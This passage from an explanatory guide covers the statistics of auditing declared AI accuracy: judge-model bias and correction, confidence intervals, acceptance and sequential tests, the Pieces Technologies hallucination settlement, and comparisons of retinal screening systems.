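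*SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* argues for tests in which the testers make the sounds themselves, at varying distances and among buildings and traffic, so that the right answers are known. SoundThinking has carried out a live-fire test, but on a quiet night, in open spaces with unusually many microphones, and without measuring false alerts. In an independent test of another gunshot detector in Virginia, the testers also set off firecrackers. Such tests can measure how often a system mistakes firecrackers for gunfire, but not what share of a city's alerts are false, because that depends on how many firecrackers people there set off. To estimate that share, an auditor could investigate a random sample of alerts much more thoroughly than patrol officers do, and report the result as a range if some alerts remain unresolved.

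### Grading by language models

Many AI systems produce free text, and people can't grade thousands of long answers cheaply. Evaluators therefore often ask a language model, known as a judge, to decide whether each answer is right. The judge's verdicts are labels, with errors of their own. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the effect with the judge's sensitivity q₁ (the share of right answers it accepts), its specificity q₀ (the share of wrong answers it rejects) and the tested system's true accuracy θ:

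share accepted = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

If q₁ and q₀ both equal 1 − e, this is the label-error formula again, but the two rates often differ. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A system with a true accuracy of 50% will score 57.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% will score 87.5%, so the score overstates the weaker system's accuracy and understates the stronger one's. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), evaluators typically publish the judge's score uncorrected and without a margin of error.

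*Metric Match* (2026) lists three well-known biases: position bias (favouring an answer because of where it appears in a comparison), verbosity bias (favouring longer answers) and self-preference (favouring the judge's own answers). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that verbosity bias was now very small, at least when judges compared pairs of answers under one set of instructions. Position bias was still severe in two judges in commercial use, though both nearly always repeated their verdicts when retested. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so the auditor should present each pair in both orders to detect this bias. Judges' rankings also moved by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a judge's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

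The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than any of these. Evaluators often include a few example verdicts in the instructions, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the mix of "yes" and "no" among them, keeping the graded answers the same. Skewing the examples towards "yes" raised measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another, while an equal skew towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. A provider could therefore raise its score substantially without changing the system. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging the results over at least four different sets of them. This removes the inflation, but the judge can still be wrong about individual answers.

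Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), two OpenAI and two Google models agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867, above the conventional minimum of 0.80. Their agreement could still reflect shared errors, which is why *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability.

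### Checking the judge against people

The auditor should have people grade a random sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. For example, in *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, three people separately labelled 997 responses. As a judge, GPT-5.5 matched their majority verdict 90.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.857, and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on the responses it graded. But Claude returned no usable verdict on about 4.5% of all 21,600 responses. An auditor has to decide in advance how to count such failures.

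AI judges do worse on some tasks. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better only 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste rather than mistakes by the judge.

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 decisions by a shop's refund agent and marks 88% of them right. Employees then grade a random 500 of the same decisions:

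| | Employees: right | Employees: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 415 | 35 | 450 |
| Judge: wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

The judge agrees with the employees on 91% of decisions, but kappa is only 0.59, and the judge accepted 35 of the 75 wrong decisions. *Reliability without Validity* found that raw agreement overstated judges' ability to tell good answers from bad by tens of percentage points.

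### Combining a few human labels with many machine grades

The auditor now has 10,000 biased grades and 500 trustworthy ones. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses both:

estimate = mean machine grade on all cases + mean of (human grade − machine grade) on the labelled cases

The judge graded 88% of all 10,000 decisions as right. On the 500 labelled decisions, the employees graded 85% as right and the judge 90%, so the correction is −5 points and the estimated accuracy is 83%. The employees' grades alone would have given 85%. The estimate is lower because the judge accepted a larger share of the labelled decisions than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many correct decisions.

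The 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, compared with 3.1 for the employees' grades alone. To get the same improvement without the judge, the shop would have to pay employees to grade about 200 more decisions. The gain depends on how often the judge and the employees disagree. If they had disagreed on 100 of the 500 decisions instead of 45, with the same average difference, the margin would have been about 3.9 points, and the auditor would have done better to ignore the judge.

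A refinement called PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = mean human grade + λ × (mean machine grade on all cases − mean machine grade on the labelled cases)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human grades. The best weight here is about 0.7, which gives 83.6% with a margin of 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues also examined an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves their formula for θ using the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity. They proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this estimator in large samples. In the refund example, the older method gives 81% with a margin of about 5 points.

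The correction works only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the judge graded. An auditor who asks people to label only the answers that look doubtful needs a different formula. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions for when earlier results influence what people label next. The auditor also needs new human labels for each system, because the judge may accept errors from one system that it would reject from another. The method assumes the human grades are correct, so if the employees misread the refund policy, grading another 10,000 decisions by machine won't correct their mistake.

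## How many cases to test and what the result allows one to say

Once the auditor has the correct answers to the test cases, she can count how many the system got right. Suppose a provider declares 98% accuracy, and the auditor draws 500 cases at random and finds that the system got 485 right, or 97%. That is one percentage point below the declared figure, but another random 500 might have given 96% or 98%. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this chance variation, and here it runs from about 95.1% to 98.2%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy of the system tested.

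The result neither refutes nor confirms the declared 98%. The interval includes 98%, but it also includes 95.5%, and a system with that accuracy makes more than twice as many errors as the provider claims. The auditor can learn more by asking separately whether the claim is false and whether the accuracy is at least some minimum.

| Question | How often chance alone would produce such a result | Answer |
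|---|---|---|
| Is the claim of 98% false? | A system that is right 98% of the time makes 15 or more errors in 8% of such tests | Not shown |
| Is the accuracy above 95%? | A system that is right 95% of the time makes 15 or fewer errors in 2% of such tests | Yes |
| Is the accuracy above 97%? | A system that is right 97% of the time makes 15 or fewer errors in 57% of such tests | Not shown |

With the customary 5% limit, she can report that the accuracy is above 95% and that the test neither refuted nor established 98%. The highest minimum accuracy she could have reported is 95.4%.

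A result "consistent with the declared figure" is only weak evidence for that figure, especially after a small test. If the auditor had tested only 50 cases and found 47 right, the interval would run from 83.5% to 98.7%, which still includes the declared 98%. She should therefore always publish the number of cases tested and the number correct. The interval also accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for wrong labels or differences between the test cases and the deployer's.

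### Three ways to calculate the interval

The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. If p is the observed accuracy and n the number of cases, the 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The Wilson interval starts from possible true accuracies instead, and keeps those that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. With z = 1.96, it is:

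(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a system would get 485 or more right in 2.5% of tests, and its upper end is the accuracy at which it would get 485 or fewer right in 2.5% of tests.

| Method | 485 right of 500 | 18 right of 20 | 20 right of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
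| Usual formula | 95.5% to 98.5% | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 95.1% to 98.2% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Exact | 95.1% to 98.3% | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |

The middle column shows the sensitivity of the hypothetical melanoma detector, which caught 18 of 20 melanomas. The provider tested 10,000 photographs, but only the 20 melanomas count towards sensitivity, so the true value could plausibly be 70%. The usual formula for the confidence interval gives an upper limit above 100% for this result, and if the detector had caught all 20, it would give a sensitivity of 100% with no margin of error.

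The formula also fails in a way that is harder to notice. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of systems whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 cases, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The failure is worse for very accurate systems. When Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a true accuracy of 95%, the intervals contained it 66% of the time with 20 cases and 40% with ten.

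Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. Anglin prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified version of Wilson's that adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data before applying the usual formula. The exact interval is probably best for an auditor whose findings a provider may contest, because only it guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true accuracy and sample size. With hundreds of cases, its extra width is negligible.

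None of these formulas works for the F1 score, which combines two proportions. The common alternative is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws thousands of new samples from the test results, with repeats allowed, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of their F1 scores. In Anglin's simulations of a rare category, the bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow, but adding one imaginary case to each cell of the table of counts largely fixed the problem.

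Anglin also calculated that if the true sensitivity is 90%, a margin of error of five percentage points requires 145 positive cases, and a margin of 2.5 points requires 562. With melanomas in 0.2% of photographs, a simple random sample would need about 72,500 photographs to include 145 melanomas, which is a strong reason to sample the melanomas separately.

### Setting an acceptance plan in advance

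If the auditor has to reach a verdict, she can fix the number of cases and the number of errors she will allow before the test starts. Factories have long inspected batches of goods in this way. She needs to agree four numbers with the provider and the users:

- the accuracy that should pass, here the declared 98%
- the accuracy that should fail, here 95%
- the provider's risk, which is the chance that a system with 98% accuracy fails
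- the user's risk, which is the chance that a system with 95% accuracy passes.

If she tests n cases and allows c errors, a system with error rate q passes with probability:

P(pass) = sum over k = 0 to c of C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

She then looks for the smallest n for which some c keeps both risks at or below 5%. The answer is 386 cases with at most 12 errors, which gives a provider's risk of 4.95% and a user's risk of 4.90%. No other number of cases works with a limit of 12, because the user's risk is just over 5% at 385 cases and the provider's risk is just over 5% at 387.

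| True accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 98% | 95% |
| 97% | 62% |
| 96% | 23% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 94% | 0.7% |

A pass is therefore good evidence that the accuracy is above 95%, but poor evidence that it is 98%, since a system with 97% accuracy passes more often than not. Distinguishing 98% from 97% with the same risks of error would take about 2,600 cases. The number of cases depends mostly on the gap between the two levels, so someone has to decide how small a shortfall is worth the extra testing needed to detect it.

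The plan also makes the verdict harder for either side to dispute. With 500 cases, a limit of 15 or 16 errors would have kept both risks below 5%, so the system with 15 errors would have passed. An auditor who chose the limit after seeing the result could have failed the system by setting the limit at 14.

### Rare errors and the rule of three

For rare and serious errors, the auditor may check hundreds of outputs without finding any. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n independent outputs contain no error is (1 − q)^n. She can rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5%. Setting it equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives:

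n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the largest error rate the verifier can't rule out is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 100 outputs without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as about 0.1%.

Stanford (2026) reported physicians' feedback on 100 AI-written hospital discharge summaries. The physicians found hallucinations in 2% and rated none as likely to cause severe harm. By the rule of three, up to about one summary in 33 could still be likely to cause severe harm. The published harm ratings add up to 110 rather than 100, so the denominator is unclear, but this hardly changes the limit.

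Whether a summary counts as harmful can depend on the definition of harm. One summary omitted that a patient had already completed a nine-day course of antibiotics and that the remaining tablets were preventive treatment for something else. A physician rated the summary as likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk.

### Pieces Technologies' one in 100,000

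Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. To support this with 95% confidence, a verifier would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the verifier found one, the required sample would rise to about 474,000.

Clinical Trials Arena reports a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel in which a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary. At that speed, checking 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or more than 250 working years, though looking only for severe errors would presumably be quicker. The researchers suggested letting Mendel's detection software make the first pass and having clinicians review its findings. If such software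 caught 90% of severe hallucinations, the auditor would have to run it on about 333,000 summaries, but clinicians would need to read only those it flagged. She could measure the share it catches by planting errors in some summaries, though planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

An honest provider could also easily fail the test. A system with half the advertised rate of severe hallucinations would still have a 78% chance of producing at least one in 300,000 summaries. Refuting the claim could take far fewer summaries. If the claim were true, a random sample of 1,000 would have at most a 1% chance of containing a severe hallucination, so finding even one would be strong evidence against the claim.

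The advertised rate had fallen quickly. In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) gave a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, which takes only about 3,000 error-free checks to support. The company also wrote the rate as "<.001", which equals 0.1% and is 100 times the 0.001% it later advertised. It had produced a million summaries by then and said it was on track for less than one severe error in a million. But the number of summaries produced is little evidence of the error rate unless somebody checked them.

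In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies. His office alleged that the company's accuracy figures "were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals". According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by then. The settlement imposed no financial penalty, but it requires Pieces to disclose what any advertised accuracy measure means and how the company calculated it, and to tell customers about the product's known limitations and risks.

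Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), it accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said did not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that there was no industry-wide system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity, and that its rate was based on an independently developed one. The settlement therefore doesn't establish the true rate. Its disclosure terms address a real problem, because at one error in 100,000 a small change in the definition of "severe" could change the rate severalfold.

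### Many cases from one patient

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Pieces' million summaries in 2023 covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each, and if the software got a patient's history wrong in one summary, it may well have repeated the mistake in the next. The auditor then has less information than the same number of independent cases would provide.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each patient contributes B cases, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two cases from the same patient, then:

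design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

effective number of cases = number of cases / design effect

Suppose the 500 cases in the first example came from 50 patients, with ten cases each and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 500 cases provide about as much information as 263 independent ones. The Wilson interval widens to between 94.2% and 98.5%, and the auditor can be less sure that the accuracy is above 95%. With 14 summaries per patient and the same correlation, the number of summaries needed to support Pieces' claim would rise from 300,000 to nearly 700,000.

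Treating texts from the same person as independent can make an interval much less reliable. Anglin simulated data in which five to 50 people each contributed about 30 texts, and intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Using the effective number of cases, with a further correction for the small number of people, brought this back to about 95%. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors, another common correction, still gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests, and that a Bayesian model of the groups worked better.

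It is better to avoid the problem by limiting the number of cases from each patient. In Anglin's calculations, 400 texts gave a margin of 4.3 points if each person contributed 10, and 9.3 points if each contributed 50. For the same reason, it is better to limit the number of questions about one document or photographs from one camera.

### Repeated runs and the NIST guidance

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so auditors often run every question several times. This gives a better estimate of the system's accuracy on those questions, but helps much less in estimating its accuracy on others.

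This distinction is central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance on statistics for AI evaluation, numbered AI 800-3. The guidance defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. A declared figure usually implies generalized accuracy, because a hospital buys a detector to use on photographs outside the provider's test set. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure if the auditor only wants to know whether a provider's published benchmark score can be reproduced.

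The two have different margins of error. Let V_b be the variance between questions, which is large if some questions are much harder than others, and V_w the average variance between runs of the same question. With n questions and K runs of each:

squared standard error for benchmark accuracy = V_w / nK

squared standard error for generalized accuracy = V_b / n + V_w / nK

Take an invented system that always answers 90% of questions correctly and gets each of the others right half the time. Its average accuracy is 95%, V_b is 0.0225 and V_w is 0.025. For a test of 500 questions, the approximate 95% margins are:

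| Runs of each question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 1.4 points | ± 1.9 points |
| 10 | ± 0.4 points | ± 1.4 points |
| 100 | ± 0.1 points | ± 1.3 points |

More runs can make the benchmark figure as precise as the auditor likes, but the margin for generalized accuracy cannot fall below about 1.3 points unless the auditor adds questions. An auditor who treated ten runs of 500 questions as 5,000 independent cases would report a margin of 0.6 points, less than half the correct margin for generalized accuracy.

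According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance, evaluators often publish one accuracy figure without making clear whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. A difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. The usual confidence interval treats each question's score as one observation. With enough questions, this interval is valid for generalized accuracy, but it is wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

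Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a method called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that:

log(chance of a right answer / chance of a wrong answer) = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

The statistical model estimates the systems' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, treating the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. In an evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, such as how their difficulties are distributed, so an auditor should check those assumptions and also publish the interval for the simple average.

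The statistical model can also show whether errors come from a few hard questions or from inconsistency on many. In an example from NIST, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks. On word problems about small tables, the models tended to give consistent results for each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, their results varied more from run to run and less from question to question. A deployer can more easily avoid errors that are concentrated on certain questions.

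NIST recommends that evaluators choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions, but it does not prescribe one formula. It announced a companion draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That draft covers how to run automated tests more generally.

### Subgroups and multiple comparisons

A sample of 500 cases used for an overall figure may include very few from some groups. If 40 cases come from patients over 80 and the system gets 38 right, its accuracy for them is 95%, but the exact confidence interval runs from 83.1% to 99.4%. Even if the auditor finds no significant difference, she can't say that the system works as well for these patients as for everyone else. By Anglin's calculations, a margin of 2.5 points at a true accuracy of 95% requires 314 cases, so achieving it for each of six groups would require nearly 1,900. An auditor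 who wants to report on a group has to plan to include enough cases from it when she draws the sample.

Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a system is 98% accurate for each of 20 groups, and the auditor tests each group separately with a 5% risk of wrongly finding a shortfall. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The auditor would then report a shortfall for a group only if that group's p-value was below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% but makes real shortfalls harder to detect.

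The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups the auditor reports, for example to 5%. She ranks the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m and so on. She then reports every group up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. With five p-values of 0.1%, 1.5%, 2.8%, 20% and 60%, the limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, so she reports three groups, while Bonferroni would allow only one.

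These corrections work only if the auditor counts every test she ran. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how web search and other conditions affect models' answers, applies Benjamini–Hochberg to its main tests and labels the rest exploratory. An audit report can do the same, with the main tests listed before anyone sees the results.

A claim may have several parts, such as a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 95%. If the detector passes only when the auditor has shown both, she doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because a bad system has to pass both. But the provider's risk increases, because a good detector with a 5% chance of failing each part can have a nearly 10% chance of failing the audit.

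### Stopping early

Stopping an audit as soon as the result looks clear saves money but makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable. If an auditor tests the claim at the 5% level after each fifth of the cases and stops at the first significant result, her risk of rejecting a true claim rises to about 14%. With ten evenly spaced tests, it rises to about 19%. A provider can exploit the same effect by watching its own results and stopping when they look favourable.

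A sequential test allows for this. For the choice between 98% and 95%, the auditor can keep a running score that starts at 1 and shows how much better 95% explains the results than 98%:

1. After each right answer, she multiplies the score by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97.
2. After each wrong answer, she multiplies it by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5.
3. If the score reaches 20, she stops and rejects the claim of 98%.
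4. If it falls to 1/20, she stops and concludes that the accuracy is above 95%.

The score, which statisticians call an e-process, works like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the provider at fair odds. If the claim is true, the chance that she ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20, however long she plays. The provider's risk therefore stays at or below 5% even if the auditor checks the score after every case. The same argument in reverse limits the user's risk.

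The system passes after 97 right answers in a row, and each error raises the number of right answers required by roughly 29 or 30. On average the test takes roughly 200 to 230 cases if the true accuracy is 95% or 98%, compared with 386 for the fixed plan. It takes longest for systems whose true accuracy is between those two levels. After 485 right answers and 15 wrong ones the score is 0.26, so the auditor would still have no verdict after 500 cases unless the score had crossed a limit earlier. She should set a maximum number of cases in advance and report the result as undecided if she reaches that maximum without a verdict.

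*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to calculate confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. It also reduces the labelling needed by choosing the most informative cases and using approximate scores for others. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies e-processes to rankings, where the tester runs every model on the whole benchmark repeatedly until the differences are clear. It limits the chance of any false conclusion across all the comparisons, but the conclusions apply only to that fixed benchmark, and more rounds can't show how the models would do on other questions.

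*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which testing stops once the estimate is precise enough, for instance when the interval is less than four points wide. This suits an auditor who wants to measure accuracy rather than reach a verdict. It works only if the system doesn't change during the test and the cases come in random order, because a test that began with the easy ones would stop with too high a figure. Bayesian probabilities remain valid whatever the stopping rule, as the paper argues, but they don't limit how often an auditor will wrongly reject true claims. If she stops as soon as a Bayesian interval excludes a declared accuracy of 98%, the provider's risk of wrongful rejection can still exceed 5%, so the e-process is safer for a pass-or-fail audit.

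## A complete audit: retinal screening systems in London and Tanzania

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among people of working age, and early treatment can prevent or delay the loss of sight. The English screening programme therefore photographs the eyes of people with diabetes every year or two, and its staff grade about 12 million photographs a year. Several companies sell AI systems that could clear the screening visits with no sign of disease and leave the rest for people to grade. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these systems on the same London patients and published the results in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, naming each company.

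### Running the systems on a sealed server

*Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team prepared the test. No open database lists the systems with European approval, so the team searched earlier studies, conference contacts and regulators' records. It found 54 companies and in May 2022 invited the 22 that seemed eligible. Five of them took part, and three more companies joined before the deadline, making eight participants out of 25 companies approached.

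The test ran on a secure server at Homerton Healthcare, the NHS trust that runs screening in north-east London:

1. Each company received 6,268 old photographs from 1,000 visits, without the human grades, to check that its software could read them.
2. The company packaged its software to run on the trust's server without an internet connection.
3. The team ran the software on the old photographs and compared the answers with those the company had obtained on its own computers. If they differed, the company fixed the problem and tried again.
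4. Once the company had confirmed that the installation was correct, the team ran the system on the real test set, which the company never saw.
5. Analysts at another institution matched the system's answers with the human grades, which the trust had exported separately.

The third step makes it hard for a company to blame a bad result on faulty installation. It doesn't prove that hospitals buy the same software that was tested, and the published list gives version numbers for only three of the eight systems. One participant, NEC, also makes the database in which the programme stores its photographs, but the team says no company had used this centre's data to develop its system.

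Getting from invitation to verified installation took between 96 and 460 days, partly because several companies had built their systems for the cloud and struggled to make them work offline. The fastest system then processed the test set in 13.5 hours, and the slowest would have taken 105 days if the team had not run several copies at once.

### Why the test needed 200,000 visits

The test set contained all 202,886 screening visits from 2021 and 2022, made by about 126,000 people, with 1.2 million photographs. Some photographs showed eyelids or hands, as happens in routine screening. About 32% of the visits were by White patients, 39% by South Asian patients and 17% by Black patients.

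Measuring overall accuracy would have required only a small fraction of these visits. The team chose this number to get equally precise results for each ethnic group on proliferative retinopathy, the rarest and most dangerous form of the disease, in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye. Only 0.5% to 1% of visits show it. With 100,000 visits, the team expected 200 to 300 cases among White patients, the same among South Asian patients, but only 100 to 150 among Black patients. If a system caught 90% of the cases in every group, the 95% confidence interval would start at 86.0% for a group with 300 cases and at 82.4% for one with 100. Doubling the visits to 200,000 would give about 600 cases each among White and South Asian patients and 300 among Black patients, and the intervals would start at 87.3% and 86.0%. The team had decided in advance that a difference of about one point was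 acceptable.

### A reference standard that favours the human graders

The right answer for each visit was the final human grade for the worse eye. An initial grader assessed every visit. If she found any retinopathy, a more experienced grader also assessed it, and sometimes a third did too. If she found none, a second person checked only one visit in ten. For the other nine, her grade became the right answer, so if she missed disease and a system detected it, the detection counted as a false positive. Probably more than 100,000 of the right answers each rested on only one grader's judgement. The graders could also see the patient's age and eyesight results, which the systems could not.

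Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that this biases any comparison in favour of the first graders. Having experts regrade 200,000 visits would have been very expensive, but regrading a random sample of the unchecked visits would have shown how large the bias was.

### Results by company

The programme calls retinopathy "referable" if it is bad enough to need assessment by a specialist. This includes moderate or worse damage to the retina, and any damage to the macula, the part responsible for sharp central vision. A system's answer counted as positive if the system reported any retinopathy or could not assess the photographs, because in both cases a person would have to look at them.

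| System | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity if ungradable visits count as disease | False positives, healthy eyes | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | Visits left for people to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 61.4% | 99.5% | 74% |
| EyeArt (EyeNuk) | 98.2% | 97.8% | 26.4% | 99.4% | 48% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 92.3% | 50.6% | 97.5% | 65% |
| OphtAI (Evolucare) | 89.8% | 83.5% | 13.2% | 95.8% | 34% |
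| DRISTi (Artelus) | 87.2% | 83.0% | 38.9% | 98.7% | 50% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 8.6% | 97.1% | 28% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 4.3% | 96.8% | 23% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 18.2% | 97.7% | 33% |

Much of the variation comes from where each company set its operating point. NEC's system missed very few referable cases but flagged most healthy patients, while MONA's flagged few healthy patients but missed about one referable case in six. However, some systems were better than others. EyeArt's sensitivity was within half a percentage point of NEC's, and it produced less than half as many false positives.

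The third column covers about 5,600 visits whose photographs the human graders could not grade, often because of a cataract or a small pupil. These patients need another examination because they may have serious disease that the photograph doesn't show. The published percentages imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these visits and MONA only about 36%.

For moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. False positives varied more. Among visits without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 54% for White patients and 38% for Black patients, and Retmarker flagged 33% for White patients and 19% for South Asian patients. Age made a large difference to some systems. For example, MONA's sensitivity for referable disease was 90% for patients under 30 and 76% for those aged 75 or over.

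### Did all eight systems pass?

pharmaphorum's *Platform tests commercial algorithms for NHS use for bias* reported that the team had concluded that all eight systems passed the test. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*, a press release from one of the institutions involved, described the technology as "proven safe for NHS".

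The English programme requires its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% for referable disease. MONA and Retmarker fell short by more than chance can explain, since even the upper ends of their confidence intervals were below 85%. If ungradable visits count as disease, five of the eight systems fall short. The paper says only that several systems met the standard.

The favourable reports are more defensible than these figures suggest. About three-quarters of the referable cases were mild retinopathy with damage to the macula, and most of the systems' misses were among these. Every system caught at least 96.7% of moderate-to-severe retinopathy and at least 95.8% of proliferative disease. Among 18,887 visits with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed between five and 24 that led to an urgent hospital referral. The programme could also have a person check everyone whose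 eyesight is 6/12 or worse (about 20/40 in American notation). With this rule, all eight systems had sensitivities above 85%, ranging from 87% to 99%. The smallest share of visits left for people to grade rose from 23% to 35%.

Whether MONA and Retmarker passed depends on whether the claim covers the software alone or the software with an eyesight check, and on whether it covers all referable disease or only the severe kinds. Fajtl and colleagues' published analysis plan listed the measures to calculate but set no pass mark, so it allows either interpretation of each point.

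The comparison with human graders also depends on what counts as detecting disease. Rudnicka and colleagues write that all eight systems did at least as well as the first graders on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. The first graders classified 95.8% of the proliferative cases as referable, the same as OphtAI's score. But a system got credit for reporting any retinopathy, and the first graders reported at least some retinopathy in 98.4% of those cases, which was enough to send the photographs to a second grader. On this more equal comparison, only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi did better than the first graders. The 98.4% is probably somewhat too high, because the reference standard favours the graders, so the other five systems may not have been worse.

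### The American test without names

An earlier American comparison found much larger weaknesses. For *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) invited 23 companies to test their systems on 311,604 photographs of military veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Five took part, with seven algorithms. The researchers agreed to hide which company made each algorithm and published the results under the letters A to G, so buyers could not tell which products had the weaknesses.

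Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. These figures aren't directly comparable with London's, because the veterans' health service refers patients with any retinopathy, even a single tiny bulge in a blood vessel. The photographs were also worse in Seattle, where staff did not routinely widen patients' pupils with drops. Graders found 16% of visits there ungradable, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff did.

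The researchers had a better reference standard than the London team for part of their data. Three eye specialists independently regraded 735 visits without seeing the original grades, and a retina specialist settled their disagreements. Measured against the resulting grades, the service's own graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. Algorithm G was the only one that was not significantly worse than the human graders on either measure. Algorithm A caught 74% of proliferative cases, while the human graders caught all of them. The published statistics imply that algorithm A missed 11 of 43, so its true sensitivity for these cases could be about 60% to 85%. Even 85% would be poor for a disease that can blind people.

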